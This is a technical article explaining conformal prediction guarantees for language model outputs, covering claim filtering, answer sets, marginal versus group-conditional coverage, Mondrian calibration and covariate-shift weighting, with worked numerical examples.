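# Conformal guarantees for language models by topic and difficulty

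## What a conformal guarantee says about a language model's answers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches a stated error rate to the output of a predictive model. The person applying it does not need to know how the model works or how good it is, only how it did on a sample of past cases with known answers. The method makes predictions less precise, so a weather model would give a range of temperatures instead of one figure, and the range would contain the true temperature on, say, 90% of days. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the idea to papers that Gammerman, Vovk and co-workers published in 1998 and 1999. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the most common variant in practice, in 2002.

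Researchers have since applied the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose answers often mix true statements with invented ones. Under a conformal guarantee, the model's output, after some further processing, is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α, the error level, is the failure rate the user allows. At α = 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 90%. Coverage is how often the output meets its correctness target, and undercoverage is coverage below the guaranteed rate. The standard guarantee applies to the average over many prompts, so it can hold even when answers on some topics, or to harder questions, fail far more often.

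### Split conformal prediction

The procedure needs a calibration set of n prompts and the model's outputs, each labelled as correct or incorrect. Each output gets a conformity score, a number that identifies which thresholds would have made it correct. Easy cases have low scores, because almost any threshold would work, and hard cases have high ones. The designer must choose the scoring rule without looking at the calibration set.

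The threshold for every future prompt is the k-th lowest of the n scores, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the half-brackets mean rounding up. A new prompt also has a conformity score, but computing it requires labelling the new output. The output is correct whenever this score is no higher than the threshold, so the guarantee depends on where the new score ranks among the n scores.

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the new prompt and the calibration prompts would not change their joint distribution. Prompts drawn independently from one fixed source satisfy this assumption, as do prompts drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool. If no two of the n + 1 scores (the n known ones and the hidden one) are equal, the hidden score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. It lies at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the k lowest,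 which has probability k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up to a whole number, coverage is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Ties can push coverage above that upper limit.

This argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, so a bad model gets the same 1 − α guarantee as a good one. However, the bad model needs a much stricter threshold, and its processed output may be of little use.

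### Filtering an answer claim by claim

For a weather forecast, the output is a range. The equivalent for a paragraph of text is less obvious, since nobody can list all the paragraphs a model might have written. Work on guarantees for long answers largely starts from the solution in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), which treats an answer as the set of all more specific statements that entail it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes the statement that names the farm and the town, along with many others. A vaguer answer corresponds to a larger set, which is more likely to contain the truth. The method makes an answer vaguer by deleting doubtful claims.

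Calibration runs as follows:

1. The language model, GPT-4 in the original tests, answers each calibration prompt.
2. A further prompt to GPT-4 splits the answer into separate claims.
3. A scoring function gives each claim a claim score, higher for claims that are more likely to be true. The most promising function in the tests was frequency scoring: the model writes five more answers to the same prompt, and GPT-4 counts how many of them contain the claim.
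4. A person labels each claim as true or false.
5. The highest claim score among the answer's false claims becomes the conformity score of the whole answer. A threshold at that level is just strict enough to remove every false claim. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible score.

The threshold is the k-th smallest of these conformity scores. A new answer then goes through the same splitting and scoring, without labels. The filter deletes claims that do not clear the threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into readable text. The proof assumes that the merging step neither adds nor drops a claim.

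Published versions differ on whether to keep a claim whose score equals the threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto keep it, and add tiny random noise to the scores to prevent ties. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, keep only claims that score above the threshold, which is safer when coarse scores make ties common.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the filtered answer contains no false claims. A single false claim counts as a failure, however many of the other claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto also derived a weaker version, which requires only a chosen fraction of the remaining claims to be true, but they found little gain from it.

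They tested the filter on 50 prompts from each of three collections: requests for biographies (FActScore), questions people had typed into Google (Natural Questions) and mathematics problems (MATH). They randomly split each set of 50 into 25 calibration and 25 test answers, repeating the split 1,000 times, and the share of fully correct answers closely matched the target. On the biographies, filtering raised this share from about 25% for unfiltered GPT-4 to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On the other two collections, the share started at around 75% and rose by about 15 percentage points, while the filter removed roughly a quarter of the claims on the Google questions and a tenth on the mathematics problems. The share of original claims that the filter keeps is called retention. It should be reported alongside coverage, because an empty answer contains no false claims and therefore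 counts as correct. Chen and colleagues found that at high target rates the filter often left answers empty or nearly empty.

### A worked example

Suppose there are nine calibration answers, claim scores lie between 0 and 1, and α = 0.2. One of the nine answers contains four claims, with scores of 0.93, 0.71, 0.62 and 0.40, and the labeller marks only the third as false. The conformity score of this answer is 0.62. A threshold of 0.62 removes the false claim, but it also removes the true claim that scored 0.40.

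Suppose the nine conformity scores are 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.81. The zero belongs to an answer with no false claims. The required position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.62. With this threshold, eight of the nine calibration answers (89%) come out right. The margin over 80% compensates for choosing the threshold on the same nine answers.

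A user now asks about a little-known botanist, and the model's answer splits into five claims.

| Claim in the new answer | Claim score | Result at threshold 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| She was a Norwegian botanist | 0.95 | kept |
| She was born in 1871 | 0.78 | kept |
| She taught in Oslo | 0.66 | kept |
| She described forty species of moss | 0.58 | deleted |
| She received a royal medal in 1910 | 0.35 | deleted |

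The output keeps three of the five claims, so retention is 60%. If the claim about Oslo is false, the answer's hidden conformity score is at least 0.66, which is above the threshold, and the output fails. Before anyone sees the data, the hidden score is equally likely to fall in any of ten places in the ranking with the nine known scores. The output fails if the hidden score is in the top two places and succeeds if it is in the other eight, so coverage is exactly 80%.

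Nine calibration answers are too few for a much stronger guarantee. At α = 0.05 the required position is ⌈10 × 0.95⌉ = 10, and there is no tenth calibration score, so the filter has to delete everything. The filter needs at least 19 calibration answers to be able to keep any content under a 95% guarantee.

### Returning a set of answers

The other way to apply the method to free text is to return several answers and guarantee that at least one is correct. The procedure in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) samples answers one at a time. It discards an answer if its estimated quality is too low or if it too closely resembles one already in the set, and it stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. The three cut-offs come from calibration data. In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per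 prompt, the average failure rate stayed within the permitted level.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses a simpler version as a baseline, which shows the link to the ranks. The model writes a fixed number of candidate answers, and a separate verifier rates each one, with lower ratings being better. The conformity score of a calibration prompt is the lowest rating among its correct candidates. If the candidates are rated 0.12 (wrong), 0.30 (correct), 0.41 (wrong) and 0.55 (correct), the conformity score is 0.30, because a cut-off has to reach 0.30 before the set includes a correct answer. At that cut-off the set holds two candidates, and the user is not told which one is correct. The threshold is again the score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and the proof is the same.

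Mohri and Hashimoto objected that sets of answers are hard to interpret and act on. This is a fair objection for a long report or a medical explanation, but less so for a trivia question. Sets also have a limit that the filter lacks, because the filter can always return an empty answer, while a set can contain only answers the model has sampled. If the samples contain no correct answer for 15% of prompts, no rule for choosing among them can reach more than 85% coverage. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) calls this lowest achievable error rate the "minimum feasible risk level". *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) derives a similar limit, and for that reason its procedure keeps prompts with no correct sample in the calibration set. Leaving them out would produce a better-looking threshold, but the guarantee would then cover only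 questions for which a correct sample exists, and a user can't tell whether a question is one of those.

### What the average can hide

In both forms, the proof assumes that the new prompt is drawn at random from the same mix as the calibration prompts. It therefore guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over the whole mix: P(output correct) ≥ 1 − α. When the prompts fall into separate groups, Angelopoulos and colleagues write marginal coverage as the average of the groups' coverage, weighted by each group's share of the prompts. The theorem bounds only this average, so coverage in an individual group can be below 1 − α.

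Suppose 80% of prompts are on common topics, with coverage of 95%, and 20% are on rare topics, with coverage of 70%. Average coverage is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90, so a 90% guarantee holds exactly. Out of 1,000 prompts, the 800 on common topics produce 40 failures and the 200 on rare topics produce 60. Someone who asks only about rare topics sees a 30% failure rate, three times the 10% that the guarantee allows on average.

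The single threshold allows this. Coverage within a group is the share of that group's conformity scores that lie at or below the threshold. Where the model's false claims tend to receive high claim scores, more of the conformity scores lie above the threshold, so coverage is lower. In the example, the threshold also filters answers on common topics more strictly than a 90% target requires, which removes true claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) measured such a coverage gap on real answers in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, with lower coverage for subjects that the model had probably seen little of in training.

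The guarantee leaves out two narrower kinds of coverage. Group-conditional coverage is the average over prompts in one named group G, such as a topic: P(output correct | prompt in G). In the example, it is 95% for common topics and 70% for rare ones. Per-prompt coverage, often called pointwise or fully conditional coverage, is for a single prompt x: P(output correct | prompt = x). A user with one question would most like to have per-prompt coverage, but no method can guarantee it for every prompt without either making further assumptions or producing useless outputs.

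### Averages over prompts, calibration sets and model samples

The probability in the guarantee also averages over things other than the prompt, and readers easily confuse them.

The promised coverage of 1 − α is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. Once a developer has collected one set and computed a threshold, that threshold's coverage is a fixed number, which may be higher or lower than promised. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of this number for independent draws without ties. With nine calibration answers and α = 0.2, it is Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.12. This implies a 44% chance that the threshold's true coverage is below 80%, and about a 20% chance that it is below 70%. With 999 calibration answers, the standard deviation falls to about 0.013. Mohri and Hashimoto saw a standard deviation of about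 0.09 across splits in their experiments. Part of that must come from the test halves, which, like the calibration halves, had only 25 answers.

Some guarantees treat this source of chance separately. Quach and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw, coverage over new prompts is at least 1 − ε. They set δ to 0.05. This is stronger than a guarantee on the plain average, but it is still marginal over prompts. More calibration data would not fix the low coverage on rare topics either. With a million calibration answers drawn from the same mix, the threshold in the example above would stabilize, and coverage on rare topics would settle at 70%.

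The other source is the model's own randomness, since a chatbot asked the same question twice will usually write two different answers. Cherian and colleagues define the unit of calibration as a prompt together with one response, its claims and their labels, so the guarantee averages over responses as well as prompts. Even per-prompt coverage is an average, because it is the share of the model's possible responses to a fixed question that are correct after filtering at a fixed threshold. If the model and the scoring function always gave the same result for the same prompt, and the labels were unambiguous, that share could only be 0 or 100%.

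The guarantee applies only to responses produced in the same way as the calibration responses. If a user regenerates an answer five times and keeps the version with the most surviving claims, the guarantee no longer applies, because the calibration answers weren't selected that way. Changing the model can also invalidate it. Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims written by GPT-4, applied the threshold to answers from other models, and found that coverage fell below the target in some cases.

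### What counts as correct

The theorem takes the labels as given, so "correct" in a conformal guarantee means correct according to the labelling procedure. Mohri and Hashimoto say their proof works for any definition of support that a labeller can apply, whether the labeller is an expert, a crowd worker or an automatic fact-checker. They labelled the claims themselves, using Google searches as a check, after finding extensive errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels. They sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted subjective claims as acceptable. Chen and colleagues used a small language model, gpt-5-nano, as the labeller and compared a sample of its judgements with human ones. Quach and colleagues counted a trivia answer as correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation. They accepted a news summary if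 it scored at least 0.35 on a standard measure of word overlap with a human summary, though a summary can reach that score and still contain a factual error.

Some labelling errors leave the guarantee intact but cause answers to lose content. *IntroConformal* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, flipped a random 5, 10 or 15% of the calibration labels and measured the error rate against the true labels, with a target of 10%. The measured rate fell from 5.4% with clean labels to below 0.1% with 15% of them flipped. Random flips turn some high-scoring true claims into apparent errors, which makes the threshold stricter than necessary.

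The same paper acknowledges that systematic errors can have the opposite effect. A labeller who accepts plausible falsehoods makes the scoring function look better than it is, so the threshold will be too permissive. If that labeller is weakest on obscure subjects, the measured coverage on those subjects will also be too high, and a comparison between topics will understate the gap in coverage.

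## Why single prompts cannot be guaranteed, and what groups allow, 2005–2021

Statisticians have proved that no method can usefully guarantee per-prompt coverage without further assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) credits an early version of this result to Vovk and co-workers in 2005. Later work usually cites the versions in two papers from 2012.

Both papers deal with distribution-free methods, whose coverage must hold for every possible distribution of cases, even if outcomes vary erratically from one case to the next. The results apply to non-atoms, which are cases with zero probability of occurring exactly, such as a reading on a continuous scale. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, studied how to predict a number from a set of measurements. They proved that if a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at almost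 every case, under every distribution, then the length of its prediction sets has no upper bound in any neighborhood of a non-atom, however small.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, extended the result to answers chosen from a finite list. At almost every non-atom, the prediction set must include each answer on the list, right or wrong, with probability at least 1 − α. For a question with four options and α = 0.1, the set therefore contains at least 3.6 options on average. Vovk also explained that the non-atom condition matters because, if exactly the same question comes up often, a method can calibrate on its past occurrences alone and produce small sets.

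### A prompt the calibration set has never contained

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that works for any kind of answer. Let P be the true distribution, x any non-atom prompt, and y any answer. Let P′ be the distribution that draws from P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise produces x with y as its correct answer.

1. Under P′, the prompt x has positive probability, and its correct answer is always y. Per-prompt coverage under P′ therefore requires the set for x to contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
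2. A calibration set of n examples from P′ includes the planted pair with probability at most nε. Without the planted pair, it looks exactly like a calibration set from P. Under P, then, the set for x contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
3. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the probability under P is at least 1 − α.

The proof assumes only that P has no atoms. A finite sample isn't enough to tell whether P is well-behaved, so a method that guards against the worst distribution also produces useless sets under well-behaved ones.

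### What a claim filter would have to delete

Text is discrete, and every prompt that someone might type has some positive probability, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models. But a similar argument does apply, and it gives almost the same result for rare prompts.

Suppose a prompt x makes up a share p of all prompts, and a second world is identical to the real one except that every claim the model makes in reply to x is false. In that world, the only correct output for x is an empty one, so a filter with per-prompt coverage must delete every claim with probability at least 1 − α. The filter receives the same response and claim scores in both worlds. The calibration labels differ only if x is among the n calibration prompts, which happens with probability at most np. In the real world, the filter therefore also deletes every claim with probability at least 1 − α − np.

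Suppose a question makes up one in a million prompts (p = 0.000001) and the calibration set has n = 1,000 prompts, so np = 0.001. At α = 0.1, the filter returns an empty answer at least 89.9% of the time, even if every claim in the original answer was true. A filter that ignores the data, deleting the whole answer with probability 90% and otherwise returning it unedited, does about as well.

An empty answer corresponds to an infinitely long interval. Cherian and colleagues describe the same correspondence between larger prediction sets and smaller filtered outputs.

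Per-prompt coverage can be achieved, at least approximately, under further assumptions. Lei and Wasserman assumed that outcomes vary smoothly between neighbouring cases, and built prediction sets whose coverage approaches 1 − α at every case as the sample size n grows. They also proved that, with d measurements per case and outcome densities of smoothness β, no method can approach the ideal sets with a worst-case error that shrinks faster than (log n / n) to the power 1/(d + 2 + 1/β). With ten measurements and β = 1, halving the error takes roughly 8,000 times as much data, and they considered their method unsuitable for problems with many measurements.

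The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for prompts. Replacing a famous scientist's name with an obscure scientist's changes only two words of a question, but it can change the model's answer from correct to made up.

### Coverage for every large set of prompts

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, looked for a useful target between marginal and per-prompt coverage. They proposed requiring average coverage of at least 1 − α over every set of cases whose probability is at least δ. Setting δ = 1 gives marginal coverage, and letting δ shrink towards zero gives per-prompt coverage. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the failure rate could not exceed 10% on any 1% of a chatbot's prompts, however someone chose them.

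There is a crude way to achieve this, which is to ask for marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. The failures inside a slice cannot outnumber the failures overall, so

P(failure | prompt in slice) ≤ P(failure) / P(prompt in slice) ≤ αδ / δ = α.

In the example, αδ = 0.001, so the filter needs marginal coverage of 99.9%. It would then fail on about 100 of 100,000 prompts. Even if all 100 failures were in the same slice of 1,000 prompts, the failure rate in that slice would be 10%.

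Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no distribution-free method can do much better than this. A guarantee for "every set of prompts" has to cover even the set on which the method happens to fail. To make this precise, Angelopoulos and colleagues imagine a very long list of cases, each with its own prompt and a settled outcome. Drawing 1,000 calibration cases and one test case from a list of a billion, rather than from the original source, changes the probability of any event by at most about 0.0005. But each prompt occurs only once in the list, so selecting a set of prompts also selects their outcomes.

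Suppose a fixed threshold fails on a share f of cases, where f is below δ. We can combine all the failing prompts with enough successful ones to form a set of probability δ. The failure rate in this set is f/δ, which has to be at most α, so f can be at most αδ, the same limit that the crude method applies.

The formal theorem is for numerical predictions when no case has positive probability. It states that the average length of the prediction sets is at least

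min over c between 0 and 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ),

where L(q) is the smallest average length that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve at marginal coverage q. At c = 1 the expression is L(1 − αδ), roughly the cost of the crude method when the underlying model is good. Smaller values of c correspond to using an even stricter level and returning an empty prediction set at random some of the time.

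At the 99.9% level, a claim filter needs at least 999 labelled answers before it can keep anything, and with exactly 999 its threshold is the highest conformity score among them. Cherian and colleagues show that even a filter with 90% marginal coverage can delete almost all of an answer, as it did with one from GPT-3.5-Turbo about how often people need a shingles vaccine.

The theorem does not rule out guarantees for a limited collection of sets chosen in advance. Barber and colleagues measured a collection's richness by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which it can pick out every possible subset. They proved that the same lower bound holds for collections with a dimension of 2n + 2 or more (in a slightly stronger sense of the term) if the data are assumed only to be exchangeable. Useful guarantees are possible when the dimension is far below δn/log²n.

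This rules out some natural ways of defining "similar prompts". Suppose software represents each prompt as a list of d numbers, and the protected sets are all the spheres in that space. This collection of spheres has VC dimension d + 1, so with 1,000 calibration examples, the lower bound still applies when d is at least 2,001. A short list of named topics avoids the problem.

### Mondrian calibration

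The standard method for named groups is Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and co-workers introduced in 2003 and developed in a 2005 book. The developer divides all possible cases into non-overlapping groups, without using the calibration data to draw the boundaries. Each group G gets its own threshold, the k-th lowest conformity score among the n_G calibration examples in that group, where k = ⌈(n_G + 1)(1 − α)⌉. A new prompt gets the threshold of its group.

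The proof of the guarantee takes the argument about ranks from split conformal prediction and applies it inside one group:

1. Suppose the new prompt belongs to G, and fix which of the calibration prompts also belong to it.
2. Reordering the cases within G doesn't change which positions hold members of G. By exchangeability, it doesn't change the joint distribution either.
3. The argument about ranks therefore applies within the group, and coverage is at least k/(n_G + 1), which is at least 1 − α.
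4. This is true for every pattern of membership, so it is true on average: P(output correct | prompt in G) ≥ 1 − α.

The chatbot in the earlier example has 95% coverage on common topics and 70% on rare ones. A random calibration set of 1,000 answers might contain 800 on common topics and 200 on rare ones. At α = 0.1, the threshold for common topics is the 721st lowest of 800 scores, and the threshold for rare topics is the 181st lowest of 200. Coverage is now about 90% for both. Out of 1,000 new prompts, about 100 still fail, but rare topics account for about 20 of these failures instead of about 60. The filter deletes more from answers on rare topics than before, and less from answers on common ones.

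Vovk tested the idea on 4,601 emails, using 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing in each of eight random splits. With a single threshold and a permitted error rate of 5%, the average error rate was 5.75% overall, but 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. Separate thresholds brought the two rates to 5.10% and 5.15%. Grouping messages one way can also hide differences that another grouping would show. The single threshold had a higher error rate on messages with few dollar signs (6.70%) than on those with many (2.86%), even though legitimate email typically has few.

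In the email test, the groups depended on the true label, which is unknown for a new message, so the method had to try each possible label. Grouping by topic is simpler, because the developer can usually assign a prompt to a topic before the model answers. Groups can also be small regions of a numerical space. Lei and Wasserman's "local validity" requires coverage within each cell of a fixed partition, and the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) classifies their construction as a special case of Mondrian prediction.

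The guarantee for a group needs exchangeability only within that group, so the calibration set doesn't have to reflect the overall mix of topics. A developer can label extra answers on rare topics, as long as the prompts are sampled at random within each topic.

### The smallest usable group

With separate thresholds, each group needs at least 19 calibration answers for a 95% guarantee. In general, a guarantee at level 1 − α requires n_G ≥ 1/α − 1 calibration answers in the group, which is 9 at α = 0.1 and 99 at α = 0.01. With fewer, the filter has to delete every claim in answers to that group's prompts. With exactly the minimum, the threshold is the highest score in the group, so one unusually bad calibration answer determines how strict the filter is for the whole group.

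Because sampling is random, a sample that meets these minimums on average will often fall short. If a topic makes up 1% of prompts, a sample of 900 contains an average of nine prompts on that topic, but it has only about a 54% chance of containing at least nine.

When a group is too small, one shortcut is to use the highest available score. This keeps some content but gives up the guarantee, because coverage is then n_G/(n_G + 1) when there are no ties. With four examples, coverage is 80%, whatever the target. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, used this shortcut to forecast Alzheimer's disease markers because they considered infinitely wide ranges useless to doctors. Among patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease, separate calibration achieved 58% coverage against a target of 95%, while a single threshold for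 all patients achieved 96% in the same group.

### A group's coverage after calibration

Even a group above the minimum size can have poor coverage, because the Mondrian guarantee, like the marginal one, is an average over calibration sets. If the few labelled answers on a topic happen to include none of the model's worst errors, the threshold for that topic will be too permissive, and users will be left with it until someone recalibrates.

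If the examples are independent draws and the scores have no ties, the Beta distribution of true coverage applies to each group separately. Replacing each score with the share of all possible scores in the group that lie at or below it gives numbers uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold's true coverage is the k-th lowest of these n_G numbers, so it has a Beta(k, n_G + 1 − k) distribution. When (n_G + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the mean is exactly 1 − α and the variance is α(1 − α)/(n_G + 2). Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability alone is not enough for this result.

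The following figures are for α = 0.1, where average coverage is 90% in every row.

| Calibration examples in the group | Distribution of true coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Beta(9, 1) | 0.090 | 23% | 13% |
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 0.065 | 20% | 8% |
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 0.030 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.0095 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

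With 19 calibration examples, there is a 42% chance that true coverage is below the 90% target, and an 8% chance that it is below 80%, meaning the failure rate is more than double the permitted 10%. If a developer calibrates 20 topics separately with 19 examples each, the chance that at least one has true coverage below 80% rises to about 82%. The guarantee still holds for every topic, because it describes average coverage over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn.

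Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) raised the same problem in engineering in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. They wanted separate error estimates for different regions of an aircraft but had little data for some of them. They argued for guarantees about the particular predictor that someone will use.

Vovk had already worked out that such a guarantee requires the developer to choose a stricter threshold, so that true coverage reaches the target with high probability over the calibration draw. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, a group needs at least 29 examples, because 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9^n is below 0.05. With exactly 29, the threshold must be the highest of the 29 scores. Average coverage is then about 97%, so the filter usually deletes more than a 90% target requires.

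Vovk advised against using categories with fewer than about 100 examples, which limits how finely a developer can divide prompts. Twenty topics with five levels of difficulty make 100 groups, which would need about 10,000 labelled answers, and more if some combinations are rare. Coarser groups need fewer labels but can hide differences in coverage, such as between common and rare diseases within a "medicine" group.

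## Weights, overlapping groups and feature-based thresholds, 2019–2023

Mondrian calibration needs groups that don't overlap, each with enough labelled answers. Between 2019 and 2023, statisticians worked out how to calibrate for a changed mix of prompts, for groups that share members, and for properties that vary by degree, such as how obscure a subject is. A 2023 method combined these guarantees in one framework.

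### Weighting the calibration scores

Under covariate shift, the mix of prompts changes, but the chance of a correct output for any given prompt stays the same. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed how to restore the guarantee using the density ratio w(x), which is how common a prompt x is in use relative to the calibration set.

Each of the n calibration scores gets a weight in proportion to the density ratio of its prompt X_i:

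weight of score i = w(X_i) / [w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)].

The new prompt x also has a weight, w(x) divided by the same total. Since its conformity score is unknown, the method places this weight at infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights, added from the lowest score up, reach 1 − α. If every density ratio is 1, each weight is 1/(n+1), and the result is the ordinary split conformal threshold.

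The proof adapts the argument about ranks:

1. Suppose we can see all n + 1 prompts and their scores, but not which prompt is the new one. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be new.
2. With a shift, prompt i is the new one with probability proportional to w(X_i). The likelihood of the data, if prompt i is new, is the likelihood without a shift multiplied by w(X_i), and only this last factor differs between prompts.
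3. The hidden score is therefore at or below the weighted (1 − α) quantile of all n + 1 scores with probability at least 1 − α.
4. Replacing the hidden score with infinity doesn't change whether the output passes. If the hidden score was above the quantile, moving it higher leaves the quantile where it was. If it was at or below the quantile, the move can only raise the quantile.

If the new prompt's own weight exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and a claim filter has to delete every claim. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration examples whose density ratios add up to 1,000, this happens when the new prompt's density ratio is above about 111. The theorem doesn't apply to kinds of prompt that could never have appeared in the calibration set.

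### A mix that moves from 80/20 to 50/50

In the earlier example, 800 of the 1,000 calibration prompts are on common topics and 200 are on rare ones. A single threshold gives 95% coverage on common topics and 70% on rare ones. If half of the prompts in use are on rare topics, average coverage with the same threshold falls from 90% to 82.5%. The density ratios are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for common topics and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for rare ones.

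| | Common topics | Rare topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration prompts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sum of density ratios | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Failures at the old threshold, weighted | 40 × 0.625 = 25 | 60 × 2.5 = 150 | 175 |
| Failures at a stricter threshold, weighted | 16 × 0.625 = 10 | 36 × 2.5 = 90 | 100 |

The weighted method raises the threshold until the failures account for no more than about 100 of the total weight of 1,000. (The new prompt's own weight, at most 2.5, makes little difference.) The last row of the table shows one possible result, with coverage of 98% on common topics and 82% on rare ones, which averages 90% for the new mix. Weighting restores average coverage for the new mix but does not guarantee coverage within each topic.

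*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) covers this kind of shift, in which only the groups' shares change. Bhattacharyya and Barber note that group-conditional coverage is strictly stronger, because if each group has 90% coverage, so does every mix of the groups. However, weighting can work with much smaller groups. Their version leaves out the new prompt's own weight, and its coverage for the new mix is at least 1 − α minus the largest value of q_k/n_k, where q_k is a group's share of new prompts and n_k is its number of calibration examples. In the table's example, the loss is at most 0.5/200, or 0.25 percentage points. With 50 equally common topics and two calibration examples on each, which is too few for Mondrian calibration, the loss is at most one percentage point.

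Weighting makes the threshold less stable, because a few heavily weighted examples can determine where it falls. Tibshirani and colleagues measured this with a standard formula for effective sample size, the square of the summed density ratios divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640.

The 1,000 weighted examples are therefore worth about 640 unweighted ones from the new mix. The team tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from airfoils, using 5,000 random splits and a target of 90%. An artificial shift lowered the unweighted method's average coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%, and weighting with the true density ratios raised it to 90.8%. With weighting, coverage varied more between splits than it had without a shift. It varied almost exactly as much with an unweighted threshold computed from only the effective number of examples.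 A chatbot developer would first have to estimate the density ratios, which is much harder for text.

The effective-size formula is a rule of thumb, and proven bounds for a particular threshold can be far more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case in which the density ratio is about 21 for a rare group and 0.99 for everything else. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio in effect divides the size of the calibration set by 21, while the formula reduces it by less than a quarter.

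Weights can also target a single group. If the new mix consists entirely of rare topics, the density ratios are 0 for common topics and 5 for rare ones. The scores for common topics then have no weight, so the threshold is the Mondrian threshold for rare topics, with an effective sample size of 200. Group-conditional coverage is therefore the same as coverage under a shift to that group. A developer who also expects the mix to change within groups can apply weights inside each one, as *KMM-CP* (2026) does for chemical compounds.

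A developer can go further and shift the mix towards prompts that resemble the user's own. Tibshirani and colleagues considered doing this with weights that shrink with distance from a chosen central prompt. The guarantee is then an average over the neighbourhood of that prompt, but the proof works only if the developer chooses the centre in advance. Each new centre needs a new calculation, and the theorem doesn't cover recentring the weights on every question as it arrives.

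### Groups that overlap

A question about a child's medicine might belong to three groups: medicine, parenting and long questions. If a developer calibrates each group separately, three thresholds apply to the question. Barber and colleagues had proposed using the strictest. This keeps coverage at or above 1 − α in every group, but it usually deletes more than necessary.

Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, instead fitted the thresholds for all groups together. The simpler of their two algorithms, BatchGCP, is a form of regression. It starts from any initial threshold and adds an adjustment λ_g for each group g that contains the prompt, so a question in three groups gets the sum of three adjustments. The algorithm chooses the adjustments that minimize the total pinball loss on the calibration set. For a conformity score S and a threshold t, the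 pinball loss is

- (1 − α)(S − t) if S is above t, so that the output fails;
- α(t − S) if S is at or below t, so that the output is correct.

At α = 0.1, the penalty for a threshold that is too permissive is nine times the penalty for one that is too strict by the same amount.

To see why this works, suppose we raise λ_g by a tiny amount ε, which changes the threshold only for members of group g. Each member whose output is correct adds αε to the loss, and each member whose output fails subtracts (1 − α)ε. At the minimum these changes must cancel, so exactly a share α of the group's members fail. The same reasoning applies to every group at once, however much they overlap.

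The second algorithm, BatchMVP, also aims for the right coverage among prompts in a group that receive the same threshold. Without this condition, a method could reach 90% coverage by deleting everything for most prompts and almost nothing for the rest. The algorithm makes repeated corrections, or patches:

1. It rounds all the thresholds to a fixed grid of values.
2. For each combination of a group and a threshold value, it calculates the gap between coverage and 1 − α. It selects the combination with the largest squared gap, multiplied by the combination's share of all prompts.
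3. It shifts the threshold for those prompts by whatever amount brings their coverage closest to 1 − α.
4. It repeats the search until the remaining gaps are within a chosen tolerance.

Every patch lowers the pinball loss by at least a minimum amount, so the process must stop. This part of the proof assumes that no narrow range of scores contains too much of the probability, which a developer can ensure by adding a little random noise to the scores. To bound the final coverage error for any combination, divide the tolerance by the combination's share of prompts and take the square root of the result. With a tolerance of 0.0001, coverage can be off by up to 1.4 percentage points for a combination that makes up half of all prompts, and by up to 10 points for one that makes up 1%.

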